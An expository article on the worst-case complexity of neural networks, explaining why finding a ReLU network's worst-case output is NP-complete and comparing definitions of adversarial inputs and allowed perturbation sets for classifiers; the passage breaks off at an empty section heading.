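# Worst-case complexity of neural networks and the definition of adversarial inputs

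## Worst-case cost and worst-case output of a trained network

The worst-case complexity of a program is the largest amount of some resource, usually running time, that the program needs on any input of a given length. Insertion sort, which orders a list by moving one item at a time into place, makes n − 1 comparisons when a list of n items is already in order and n(n − 1)/2, its worst case, when the list is in reverse order. Worst-case bounds are deliberately pessimistic because they must hold for every input, including one that an opponent has picked to slow the program down.

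A neural network is also a program. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and computes new numbers from them, such as a score for each possible label. Training sets the constants in this computation, called weights, which usually stay fixed afterwards. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) notes that small, carefully chosen changes to an image can make an accurate network change its answer. An image altered in this way is an adversarial input, meaning an input that an opponent can choose from an allowed set and on which the network fails by some stated criterion. An ordinary network takes as long to process an adversarial input as any other image, so the input is a worst case for the network's output rather than for its running time.

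### Running time

Spielman and Teng, in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, write the classical definition as

C_worst(n) = max T(x), over all inputs x of length n,

where T(x) is the time that the algorithm takes on x. Average-case running time puts the expected value of T(x), for an x drawn at random, in place of the maximum. Smoothed running time keeps the maximum over x, but counts for each x the expected time after a slight random disturbance of it. They devised the smoothed measure for the simplex method, a standard procedure for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. The method is quick in practice although contrived problems make it very slow, and its smoothed running time grows only polynomially. A smoothed measure can escape bad inputs that lie isolated among harmless ones, an advantage that *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* (2020) stresses.

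All three measures are equal for a fixed feedforward network, in which numbers pass through a series of layers from input to output without loops. The designer sets the number of layers, and the operations in each, before any input arrives. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) notes that depth controls the computation time, and that the experimenter has to decide in advance how much computation an input will get. *Dynamic Neural Networks* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2021) likewise observes that static models handle "easy" and "hard" inputs with identical computation. T(x) is therefore a constant, equal to its maximum, average and smoothed value. The input length n is also fixed, since a network built for images of 784 pixels accepts exactly 784 numbers.

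There are exceptions. Some designs stop early on easy inputs, and on real chips the timing can depend on the numbers involved. *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers* (2026) addresses this timing leak. Engineers also compute a worst-case time when a deadline matters. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) derives a guaranteed maximum of 82.83 milliseconds for the controller of a small racing car that must act every 100 milliseconds. The guarantee depends on fixed-point arithmetic, because the duration of floating-point operations is hard to predict. The bound follows from the processor and the program, so deriving it didn't require searching through camera images for the slowest one.

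### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

The phrase "worst-case complexity of a neural network" can therefore refer to three different things.

Inference cost is the number of operations in one run of the network, called a forward pass. For a fixed feedforward network, the design determines this number.

The worst-case output is the highest failure score the network can produce on any input from an allowed set. It has no units of time.

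The time needed to find the worst-case output is the running time of a separate program, which takes the network and the allowed set as input and must report the maximum. The classical definition of worst-case complexity applies to this program, but the inputs that grow longer and harder are now networks. A hard instance is a network together with a set, not an image alone.

A network may run in a millisecond and behave well on every allowed input, even though confirming that good behaviour would take an infeasible amount of computation.

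### A network with four units

In a ReLU network, each unit (the network's basic element) forms a weighted sum z of the numbers it receives, adds a constant, and outputs max(0, z), the "rectified linear unit" function that gives the network its name. A unit is active when its output is positive. A last step combines the outputs of the final layer of units in one more weighted sum. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, builds large networks of this type from a block that is small enough to check by hand:

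g(x) = (2/3)·[ReLU(x₁ − 1/2) + ReLU(x₂ − 1/2) + ReLU(x₃ − 1/2)] − ReLU((x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/3 − 1/3)

Each of the three inputs lies between 0 and 1, so the allowed set is the unit cube [0,1]³. The function's values at four points give an idea of how it behaves.

| Input | (2/3) × sum of the first three units | Fourth unit | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
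| (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | 0 | 1/6 | −1/6 |

Every row takes fifteen elementary operations, counting a comparison with zero as one. This inference cost is the same for every point of the cube.

If a high value of g counts as failure, the worst-case output is 1/3. Trying more points could not prove this, but a short argument does. For any number t between 0 and 1, (2/3)·ReLU(t − 1/2) is at most t/3. Let S be the sum of the three coordinates. The first three units together contribute at most S/3, and the fourth subtracts S/3 − 1/3 whenever S exceeds 1, so g(x) is at most the smaller of S/3 and 1/3. It equals 1/3 only when every coordinate is 0 or 1 and at least one is 1, so the network reaches its maximum only at seven of the cube's eight corners.

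A search that only climbs uphill can miss all seven. At (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) only the fourth unit is active, so g rises as the coordinates shrink. A climb from there ends on a plateau around the origin where g is 0, and a searcher who stopped there would report a worst-case output of 0.

### Infinitely many inputs

Insertion sort has a worst case because n items have only finitely many orderings, but the cube contains infinitely many points, and an infinite set of values need not have a largest one. For example, g has no maximum on the whole of three-dimensional space, since at (t, 0, 0) with t above 1 it equals t/3, which grows without limit. On the cube without its surface, g gets arbitrarily close to 1/3 but never reaches it. A continuous function, such as one computed by a ReLU network, always attains a maximum on a set that is bounded (it fits inside some finite box) and closed (it contains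 its own boundary).

The allowed set is usually a norm ball, the set of all inputs within a distance ε of a given input. The max-norm measures distance as the largest change in any single coordinate, the 1-norm as the sum of the sizes of all the changes, and the 2-norm as ordinary straight-line distance. In three dimensions, these balls are a cube, an octahedron and a round ball, respectively. For an image, a max-norm ball allows every pixel to change by up to ε. The choice of norm affects the mathematics because, as Wurm (2024) explains in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, linear inequalities describe the flat-sided balls of the max-norm and the 1-norm, while the 2-norm ball has a curved boundary.

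Once the allowed set is fixed, Dvijotham and colleagues treat the search for failures as a maximisation. If an opponent wants the network to label an image of a cat as a dog, the score to maximise is the network's output for "dog" minus its output for "cat". If the largest score in the ball is below zero, the output for "cat" is higher than the output for "dog" for every input in the ball. The same method works for other allowed sets, such as the images that differ from the original in at most k pixels. An upper bound on the maximum is enough for a proof if the bound is below zero, so the exact maximum isn't needed.

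The infinitely many inputs to a ReLU network can be grouped into finitely many sets by which units they activate. For a given input, each unit is either active or inactive, and the input's activation pattern records which units are active. All inputs with the same pattern pass through the same weighted sums with the same units switched off, so the network is a single linear function (plus a constant) on that set, which is called a linear region. A network with s units has at most 2^s activation patterns. For g the limit is 16, and 12 of the patterns occur in the cube. For example, the first three units cannot all be active while the fourth is inactive, because three coordinates above 1/2 add up to more than 1.

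Papers define linear regions in different ways. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, identify six non-equivalent definitions in common use. Some distinguish regions by activation pattern, while others use only the function that the network computes, so two neighbouring pieces with the same formula may count as one. The choice of definition does not affect the count for g, because each of its pieces has a different formula, but for other networks two papers can report different counts for the same network and both be correct.

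A ReLU network divides a cube of inputs into flat-sided pieces and is linear on each, so its output on a piece is largest at a corner. Checking the corners of every piece therefore gives the worst-case output over the cube in a finite calculation, though the number of pieces may be exponential in the number of units.

The Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in output to change in input, gives a cruder bound. For a ReLU network it equals the steepest slope on any of the linear regions. The constant of g on the cube is 1 when changes in the input are measured in the max-norm. Every point of the cube is within 1/2 of the centre, where g is −1/6, so g is at most −1/6 + 1/2 = 1/3 on the cube. This bound happens to equal the true maximum. The same reasoning from the origin gives a bound of 0 + 1 = 1, which is valid but three times the true maximum.

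### The cost of finding the worst-case output

Describing how running time grows with network size requires a measure of size, so the data must consist of finitely many bits. The standard convention is to restrict the weights to rational numbers. Stargalla and colleagues count one bit for each fraction plus the binary digits of its numerator and denominator, so the weight 2/3 takes five bits. Soltanalian uses two separate measures: the number of units plus the number of nonzero coefficients, and the length in bits of the longest number. The inputs can still be any real numbers in the allowed set.

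A network that joins many copies of the four-unit block, each encoding one clause of a logical formula, illustrates the gap between running a network and finding its worst-case output. Soltanalian proves that such a network always attains its maximum at some corner of the input cube. With 3 inputs, there are 8 corners to check. With 300 inputs and 1,000 blocks, one forward pass takes under 20,000 operations, but there are 2³⁰⁰ corners, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. This count alone doesn't prove that the problem is hard, because a better method might not need to check every corner, so claims about all possible methods require complexity classes.

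P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input. NP contains the problems for which every "yes" has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. coNP contains the problems for which every "no" has such a certificate. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time program for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and it is complete for a class if it is hard for the class and belongs to it. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

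Verification means deciding whether the output has a stated property for every allowed input. For example, the property g(x) ≤ 0.3 does not hold on the whole cube, because it fails at (1, 0, 0). The property g(x) ≤ 1/3 does hold, but the proof had to cover the whole cube because no single point can show this. Since a single counterexample makes a "no" easy to check, verification looks like a problem in coNP.

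Inputs are real-valued, so a violating input might have no short description. Wurm therefore uses the activation pattern as the certificate. For g(x) ≤ 0.3, the certificate could be "first unit active, the others inactive". Under that pattern g equals (2/3)(x₁ − 1/2), and the checker only has to decide whether some point of the cube satisfies x₁ > 1/2, x₂ ≤ 1/2, x₃ ≤ 1/2, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1 and (2/3)(x₁ − 1/2) > 0.3. A program can solve this system of linear inequalities in polynomial time. The proof works for allowed sets with flat sides, and Wurm notes that it fails for the 2-norm.

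Maxima can be harder to locate or compute without fractional weights and linear pieces. *Invitation to Real Complexity Theory* (Kawamura and Ziegler, 2018) surveys functions on the interval from 0 to 1 under a convention where a program receives ever better approximations to x and must return f(x) to within 2⁻ⁿ. Here n measures the precision of the answer, because the input is infinite. Under this convention a program can compute the maximum value of any computable function, but some smooth computable functions attain their maximum at no computable point. For one smooth function computable in polynomial time, a polynomial-time method of finding the largest value between 0 and any given x would imply P = NP. That function has a single input variable, so high dimension is not the only source of difficulty. Lenore Blum, Mike Shub and Steve Smale proposed another convention, in which an idealised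 machine handles a real number as one object and adds or multiplies exactly in one step; *A Theory of Complexity, Condition and Roundoff* (2014) recounts its history.

The Lipschitz constant does not provide a general way to avoid the search. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for ReLU networks with one hidden layer (a layer of units between input and output), which is the depth of g.

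## Definitions of an adversarial input

Searching for the worst adversarial input requires specifying the set of allowed inputs, the criterion of failure, and the adversary's knowledge and computing power. Wang, Webb and Rainforth point out in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) that several definitions are in use and that authors often leave theirs implicit. The choice of definition matters for complexity because a bound that holds under one definition may fail under another.

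### The criterion of failure

Write h for the classifier, c for the truth (the function that gives every input its correct label), x for the original input and x′ for the altered one. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions in the literature by the label with which each compares h(x′):

- error region: h(x′) ≠ c(x′), so the classifier is wrong about the altered input;
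- prediction change: h(x′) ≠ h(x), so the classifier's answer has moved;
- corrupted instance: h(x′) ≠ c(x), so the classifier fails to recover the original's correct label.

To score a whole classifier, they take the probability that an adversary with budget r succeeds on an input x drawn at random from the data. For the error region this is

Risk_r(h, c) = Pr[ some x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ r has h(x′) ≠ c(x′) ],

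where d is the distance, and the other two risks differ only in the last inequality. With r = 0 the error-region risk is the ordinary error rate. A companion measure, robustness, is the average distance from x to the nearest adversarial x′.

The three definitions coincide if the original prediction is correct, h(x) = c(x), and the truth does not change nearby, c(x′) = c(x). The second assumption is called "truth proximity". When both hold, c(x′), h(x) and c(x) are the same label, so comparing h(x′) with any of them gives the same result. Truth proximity alone makes the error-region and corrupted-instance definitions agree. Both assumptions are nearly true for accurate image classifiers and small changes, and Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, treat the three definitions as nearly equivalent in practice.

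The definitions give different results in an example with three bits. The true label is x₁ ∧ x₂, which is 1 when the first two bits are both 1 and 0 otherwise. The classifier has learned x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃, which needlessly requires the third bit to be 1 as well. Both formulas are monotone conjunctions, meaning that they join variables by "and" and negate none of them. Diochnos and colleagues use this class for their own comparison. Distance is the number of bits that differ (the Hamming distance), and the adversary may flip one bit.

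| Original x | c(x), h(x) | Altered x′ | c(x′), h(x′) | Error region | Prediction change | Corrupted instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | 1, 1 | (1,1,0) | 1, 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| (1,1,1) | 1, 1 | (0,1,1) | 0, 0 | no | yes | yes |
| (0,1,0) | 0, 0 | (1,1,0) | 1, 0 | yes | no | no |
| (1,1,0) | 1, 0 | (1,1,1) | 1, 1 | no | yes | no |

Starting from (1,1,1), the altered input (1,1,0) is adversarial under every definition. The altered input (0,1,1) is adversarial under two of them, even though the classifier labels it correctly, because the flip changes both the true label and the classifier's output. Starting from (0,1,0), the alteration changes the true label but not the classifier's output. The classifier therefore mislabels the altered input, which is adversarial only under the error-region definition.

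In the last row, the classifier is wrong on the original input and right on the altered one, which still counts as a prediction change. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) avoids this case by treating the prediction-change criterion as meaningful only if the classifier gets the unaltered image right. The first and last rows describe the same pair of points, with the original and altered inputs swapped. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) raises this ambiguity, since each point is a nearby input with a different prediction from the other, but keeps the usual definition.

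Under the corrupted-instance criterion with one flip, the flawed classifier fails at four of the eight inputs. The true function, x₁ ∧ x₂, fails at six when scored against itself, because one flip can change its value everywhere except at (0,0,0) and (0,0,1). Choosing the formula with fewer failures would therefore mean choosing the wrong one. Under the error-region criterion, the true function has risk 0 and the classifier has risk 1/2, because its only mistake, (1,1,0), and the three inputs one flip away from it make up half of all inputs.

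Measured robustness differs more between the definitions when the conjunction is larger. Diochnos and colleagues ran a standard learning algorithm, FIND-S, on inputs of 100 random bits. FIND-S starts from the conjunction of all 100 variables and drops every variable that is 0 in a training example with true label 1. When the true formula has 20 variables or more, fewer than one in a million random inputs satisfy it, so a training set of 7,232 examples almost never contains a positive example and FIND-S almost always returns all 100 variables. The average error was below one in 10,000. To change such a classifier's prediction, an adversary must turn every 0 in the input into a 1, which takes about 50 flips. To make it err, the adversary only has to satisfy the true formula, which takes about 10 flips for 20 variables. In that case, the classifier is about five times as robust by the prediction-change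 and corrupted-instance measures as by the error-region measure.

Diochnos and colleagues make the error-region definition their default based on this evidence. Their bounds on how far an adversary has to move an input use this definition, as do the bounds in Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody's *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018).

Most experimenters instead use the corrupted-instance criterion because, as Wang and colleagues explain, nobody has labels for the altered points, so c(x′) typically can't be measured. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) also uses this criterion. The search described earlier, which maximises the score for "dog" minus the score for "cat" over a ball, uses the corrupted-instance criterion if "cat" is the picture's correct label and the prediction-change criterion if "cat" is only the network's original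 prediction.

A stricter definition avoids the problem in the second row of the table. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, require that x′ lie in the domain on which the truth is defined, that it keep the true label of x, and that the classifier mislabel it. Only the first of the four rows meets these conditions. Diochnos and colleagues describe a similar hybrid definition from earlier work, in which h(x′) must differ from both c(x) and c(x′). The two definitions are equivalent when there are only two labels and the inputs lie in the domain, but they can differ when there are more labels. If an adversary turns a picture of a cat into a real picture of a dog and the network classifies it as a ship, the hybrid definition counts the result as adversarial and the stricter one doesn't.

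### Constant in the ball or exact in the ball

The choice of criterion also affects what a learning algorithm can achieve. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) uses two of the criteria under other names. It calls the corrupted-instance criterion "constant-in-the-ball", under which a classifier h is right at x if h(z) = c(x) for every z in the ball around x, as though the true label were constant there. It calls the error-region criterion "exact-in-the-ball", under which h is right at x if h(z) = c(z) for every z in the ball, so each prediction is compared with the true label at that point.

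Under the constant-in-the-ball definition, even a classifier that is always correct can have the maximum risk of 1. For example, a parity function outputs 1 when an odd number of certain chosen bits are 1, so flipping any chosen bit changes the true label at every input. If an adversary can flip one bit, the true parity function has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 1 with respect to itself. Gourdeau and colleagues therefore prefer the exact version.

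The exact version is also hard to satisfy. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the correct label is x₁ or x₂, and the two bits are equal in all the data. No sample reveals which rule is correct, and a learner that picks either one has zero ordinary error. But an adversary who flips one of the two bits reaches a point where the rules disagree, and any classifier's output there is wrong under one of them. The classifier's expected robust risk is therefore at least 1/2, however much data it was trained on.

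That example relies on contrived data, but for monotone conjunctions the difficulty persists even when the inputs are uniformly random strings of n bits. Gourdeau and colleagues show that a learner can reach a low error-region risk from a number of examples polynomial in n if the adversary can flip at most a constant multiple of log n bits, but that no learner can do so if the number of allowed flips grows faster than log n.

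The impossibility proof uses two conjunctions with no variable in common. Suppose inputs have n = 1,000 bits and each conjunction has 40 variables. A random input satisfies a given conjunction with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion, so a million training examples will almost certainly all be labelled 0, whichever conjunction is the target. At least half of all inputs have 20 or more of the second conjunction's 40 bits set to 1. On such an input, an adversary with 20 flips can set the rest to 1, which makes the second conjunction true and almost always leaves the first false. Whatever label the learner's classifier gives the changed input is then wrong for one of the two possible targets. In the general argument, the expected risk stays above 0.1.

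This threshold concerns the number of examples, not running time, and it depends on how the learner gets them. A learner that can request the label of any input can start from the all-ones string, set each bit to 0 in turn, and find the true formula with about n requests. The thesis *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) reports further results of this type for decision lists (chains of if-then rules) and states that researchers have studied the exact-in-the-ball notion much less than the constant one.

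With real-valued inputs, the exact criterion has a more basic problem, because checking it means comparing h and c at infinitely many points. Gourdeau and colleagues observe that even for rational inputs, a search can confirm that a failure exists but may run forever when there is none. ReLU networks avoid this problem under the other two criteria, because the label for comparison is fixed in advance and the network is linear on each of finitely many pieces. The exact criterion also requires a description of c, and we have no such formula for the true labels of photographs.

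### The allowed set

Most papers let the adversary choose from a norm ball. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* uses a max-norm ball of radius 8/255, which it describes as the most common setting for CIFAR, a collection of small labelled photographs. In this ball, each colour value may change by up to 8 of its 255 steps. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) states that the choice of norm is a practical one. An attack program usually works in small steps, and moving its candidate back to the nearest point of the ball after each step takes little computation.

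Another reason for using a small ball around a labelled image is that every point in it can take that image's label, since everything close enough to a picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) call this label propagation in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, and note that it is difficult to evaluate a model automatically anywhere else in the input space. Researchers pick the ball so that truth proximity will hold, which mostly removes the disagreement over criteria.

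Gilmer and colleagues are the best-known critics of norm balls. They found that well over fifty papers on defences use the same rules, under which the adversary receives a random image and may change it by at most ε in some norm. Many of these papers cite security as their motive, but real attackers are not bound by such a limit. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five kinds of freedom that an attacker might have.

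| What the attacker may submit | Starting point | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A change that no person could detect | Given | No compelling case found |
| Any change that keeps the content | Given | A pirated boxing match, cropped or re-filmed to get past a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks ordinary to a person | Free | A disguise that fools a face-recognition camera while guards look on |
| Anything that carries a required content | Free | Spam, or malware that must still run |
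| Anything at all | Free | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

Small norm balls fit the first row best, but still poorly. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice but is a large change in any of the usual norms, and two images at the same distance from an original can look entirely different from each other. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign could also knock the sign over instead of subtly altering it.

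Gilmer and colleagues also tested the strongest defence then known for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. It was built to resist max-norm changes of up to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and nobody had broken it within that limit. They altered only background pixels, those more than two steps from the strokes of the digit. The digits stayed legible, but the defence failed on every one. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also defeated it, after a median of six tries. The defence's robustness within the max-norm limit did not extend to these other changes, which any reader of digits would ignore.

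Muthukumar and colleagues also object to norm-ball definitions, for a reason that does not depend on security. They alter a photograph of a rose hip in two directions by the same max-norm amount. When the change is large enough, one altered picture still shows a rose hip and the other shows something else. If the ball around the original contains both pictures, a classifier that labels everything in the ball a rose hip is wrong about the second. A smaller ball excludes the first picture, even though that change is harmless. They conclude that perfect robust accuracy under a norm ball may be neither achievable nor desirable.

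Researchers who use norm balls can reply that nobody has a workable substitute. Gilmer and colleagues concede that no known function determines whether a change preserves an image's content, and that some of the best available measures of image similarity are neural networks. According to Muthukumar and colleagues, all such measures are also open to attack. Ian Goodfellow, who helped introduce the norm-ball problem and co-wrote the 2018 critique, partly disagrees with the critique in its own text. He regards work on small perturbations as basic research that may bear on security later. He also disputes the emphasis on the volume of inputs on which a model errs, arguing that attackers care more about whether an error is easy to find and repeat, and whether other models share it.

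The critics reply that work on the toy problem has produced few insights that apply beyond it. Its best solutions optimise the norm-ball measure directly and don't seem to generalise to other attackers. The critics suggest testing a defence on whole families of content-preserving changes held back during training.

The norm ball is hard to give up in complexity theory because a proof about a maximum needs a precisely defined set of inputs. Such a proof applies only to inputs in that set. For example, a guarantee for a ball of radius 8/255 around an image does not cover the same image shifted by one pixel.

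A recent proposal by Muthukumar and colleagues tries to define the allowed changes precisely without limiting them equally in all directions. At each input, they call a direction unsafe if moving far enough along it changes the true label. They measure how far a change δ reaches along each unsafe direction, divide by the distance at which the label would change, and take the largest ratio as the threat of δ. The allowed set contains every change whose threat is at most ε. In their experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the set includes noise, blur and compression with large norms but excludes changes that alter the label. The set is convex, so existing attack programs can use it with little modification. In practice, the unsafe directions come from training examples with other labels, so a different training sample would give a somewhat different set.

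Classical complexity theory uses a simpler convention and allows every input of a given length. This works for sorting because every list has a correctly sorted version, but most grids of pixels are noise and have no correct label. Muthukumar and colleagues exclude such inputs from their definition because a classifier is not required to label inputs outside the domain. This exclusion suits an animal classifier better than a phone's face lock, which has a correct response to every camera input because it should refuse anything that is not the owner's face.

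The unrestricted set is useless under the prediction-change criterion, because every classifier fails at every input x unless it is constant. If it isn't constant, some x′ always has a different prediction from x.

### Knowledge and computing power

All of these definitions concern whether a bad x′ exists, but Diochnos and colleagues stress that finding it may be computationally infeasible. A defence is therefore stronger if it holds against an adversary with unlimited time, and an attack is stronger if it runs in polynomial time. Some cryptographic proofs depend on the difference between x′ existing and being feasible to find.

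An adversary's access to the network matters as much as its time. A white-box adversary has the network's weights, while a black-box adversary can only submit inputs and see the outputs, perhaps a limited number of times. Knowing the true function is separate from either kind of access. In the three-bit example, an adversary who knows both the true formula and the classifier's can start at (1,1,1) and produce an error at once by flipping the third bit. An adversary who knows only the classifier, x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃, can't tell which flip causes an error, because the variables are interchangeable and every flip changes the prediction, so it has to guess, with a one-in-three chance of success.

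It also matters whether the attacker or the defender moves first. Gilmer and colleagues note that if the attacker must fix a method before seeing the network, the method's outputs form a fixed distribution and the defender can train on samples from it. Most work on defences assumes that the defender moves first, as in classical worst-case analysis, where the opponent picks the input after the program is fixed.

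Papers often define robust accuracy against an unlimited adversary but measure it against a limited one. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* defines it as the share of test images for which no adversarial change exists in the ball. Since no one can search the whole ball exhaustively, experimenters run several strong attack programs and count an image as safe if all of them fail. The measured value is therefore at least as high as the true robust accuracy, and the size of the gap depends on the attacks.

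Wang and colleagues replace the adversary's worst-case x′ with a random one and measure the probability that the network fails, which is analogous to average-case running time. Their example is a medical scanner with random noise, where a network that withstands 95% of all disturbances may serve patients better than one that is perfectly safe on 80% of images and often wrong on the rest. They offer the measure as a complement to the worst case, and a network with a low probability of failure can still have adversarial inputs.

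An adversary can, then, define the worst input to a neural network in much the way that it defines the worst list for a sorting program. For an allowed set A(x) and a score s that measures failure, the worst-case output is

W(h, x) = max s(x′), over all x′ in A(x),

provided that the maximum exists. An adversary with limited time or access reaches some value no greater than W. For sorting, convention has long since fixed the set as all lists of length n, the score as the number of steps, and the adversary as unlimited, so people speak of the worst case as a property of the program. For a network W also depends on A and s, and through s often on the truth. Let s be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and take the three-bit classifier at (1,1,1) once more. With one flip of any bit allowed, its worst case under the error-region criterion is 1. If the adversary may flip only the first two bits,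 it is 0. Under the corrupted-instance criterion, with the same two bits, it is 1 again.

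## Proofs about the cost of finding an adversarial input

The decision problem is whether a ReLU network's output exceeds a threshold τ for some input in a given box. The network has rational weights and one output, and the box restricts each input coordinate to the range between two given limits. If the output is a failure score, "yes" means that the box contains an adversarial input. A max-norm ball is a box, so the problem includes the usual setting for attacks on image classifiers. The problem is NP-complete, and the proof shows separately that it is in NP and that it is NP-hard.

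### Checking a proposed answer

Membership follows from Wurm's certificate, the activation pattern. The earlier example had one hidden layer, but four steps check a pattern for any number of layers:

1. Create a variable for each input coordinate and a variable y for each unit's output.
2. Write each unit's weighted sum z in terms of the variables that feed it. If the pattern marks the unit active, require z ≥ 0 and y = z. Otherwise require z ≤ 0 and y = 0.
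3. Add the limits of the box, and find the largest network output that satisfies every requirement.
4. Accept if this largest output exceeds τ.

Every requirement is a linear equation or inequality, so step 3 is a linear program (maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints), which a computer can solve in polynomial time. If an adversarial input exists, it meets all the requirements for its own pattern, so the checker accepts that pattern. Conversely, if the checker accepts a pattern, the solution of the linear program contains an adversarial input. A unit with z = 0 can have either mark, because its output is 0 in both cases.

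Without the certificate, a program could run this check on all 2^s patterns of a network with s units. Only the choice of pattern makes the problem hard. Wurm shows that if every unit passes on its weighted sum unchanged, there is no pattern to choose and the problem is in P.

### From a logical formula to a network

One way to show that the problem is NP-hard is to translate a known NP-hard problem into it. Soltanalian starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. The formula joins m clauses by "and", so every clause must be true. Each clause joins three literals by "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation.

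The four-unit block g described earlier translates the single clause "X₁ or X₂ or X₃", with 1 for true and 0 for false. At a corner of the cube, it outputs 1/3 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. For a negated variable, the block takes 1 − xᵢ instead of xᵢ as input, which only flips the sign of a weight and changes a constant. A formula with m clauses becomes a network with one hidden layer of 4m units, whose output is the sum of the m blocks. The blocks share the same inputs, one for each variable.

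At a corner of the cube, the output is one third of the number of true clauses. Let u be the smallest number of clauses that an assignment can leave false. The best corner then gives (m − u)/3, and Soltanalian proves that no other point of the cube does better:

max g(x) = (m − u)/3, over all x in the cube.

The maximum is m/3 if the formula is satisfiable, because u is then 0, and at most (m − 1)/3 otherwise. A program that decides whether the maximum exceeds (m − 1)/3 would therefore also decide whether the formula is satisfiable. The translation takes one pass through the formula, so a polynomial-time program for the network problem would imply P = NP.

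A small unsatisfiable formula shows the effect of a false clause. Three variables can be negated in eight ways, which gives eight clauses, from "X₁ or X₂ or X₃" to "not X₁ or not X₂ or not X₃". The formula requires all eight to be true, but every assignment makes exactly one of them false. For example, (1, 0, 1) falsifies "not X₁ or X₂ or not X₃". So u = 1, and the network of 32 units has a maximum of 7/3, which it reaches at all eight corners.

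Soltanalian pairs this network with another of the same size, whose formula replaces the clause that is false at (0, 0, 0) with a copy of one of the other seven. All eight clauses are then true at (0, 0, 0), so the maximum is 8/3. A program with the threshold 5/2 has to distinguish the two networks, although their formulas differ in only one clause. It can do this by checking eight corners when there are three variables, but with 300 variables no known method avoids exponential time on every formula.

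The networks in this construction are otherwise simple. They have a single hidden layer, at most three inputs per unit, and weights between −1 and 1.

### Why fractional inputs do not help

An assignment makes each variable either true or false, but the cube also contains fractional inputs such as (0.6, 0.3, 0.5). A continuous problem can be much easier than its discrete counterpart. For example, linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, but they generally become NP-hard when the variables must be whole numbers. The proof therefore has to show that no fractional input scores higher than every corner.

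Write ℓ for the value of a literal (xᵢ or 1 − xᵢ) and δ for the distance from xᵢ to the nearer of 0 and 1. A literal's unit contributes

(2/3)·ReLU(ℓ − 1/2) = (ℓ − δ)/3.

If ℓ is at least 1/2, then δ = 1 − ℓ and both sides equal (2ℓ − 1)/3. If ℓ is below 1/2, then δ = ℓ and both sides are 0. Let S be the sum of the three literals in a clause and D the sum of their three distances. The first three units contribute (S − D)/3, and the fourth subtracts (S − 1)/3 whenever S exceeds 1. The block's output is therefore

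(min(S, 1) − D)/3.

The clause earns credit for the truth of its literals, up to a limit of 1, and pays a penalty for every fraction.

Suppose we round each coordinate to 1 if it is at least 1/2 and to 0 otherwise. If a clause is true after rounding, its block outputs 1/3, and by the formula it could not have output more before. If the clause is false after rounding, its block outputs 0, and each literal was at most 1/2 before rounding, so each ℓ equalled its δ, S equalled D, and min(S, 1) − D was at most 0. Rounding therefore never lowers any block's output or the total.

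For example, at (0.6, 0.3, 0.5) the clause "X₁ or X₂ or X₃" has S = 1.4 and D = 1.2, so its block outputs −0.2/3, about −0.07. After rounding to (1, 0, 1), the block outputs 1/3. The literals of the clause "not X₁ or X₂ or not X₃" have values 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, and its block also outputs about −0.07 before rounding. Rounding makes this clause false, but its block's output still rises to 0.

The construction needs the penalty D. If the blocks output min(S, 1)/3 instead, every block would reach its full 1/3 at the centre of the cube, where every literal is 1/2 and S is 3/2 for every clause. The maximum would then be m/3 whether or not the formula is satisfiable.

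Soltanalian also tested the identity on 18 random formulas with 18 to 47 clauses. Each time, the maximum found by an exact optimiser matched (m − u)/3 to within 10⁻¹⁴. The proof doesn't depend on this test, which would have exposed a mistake in the weights.

### Other hardness proofs

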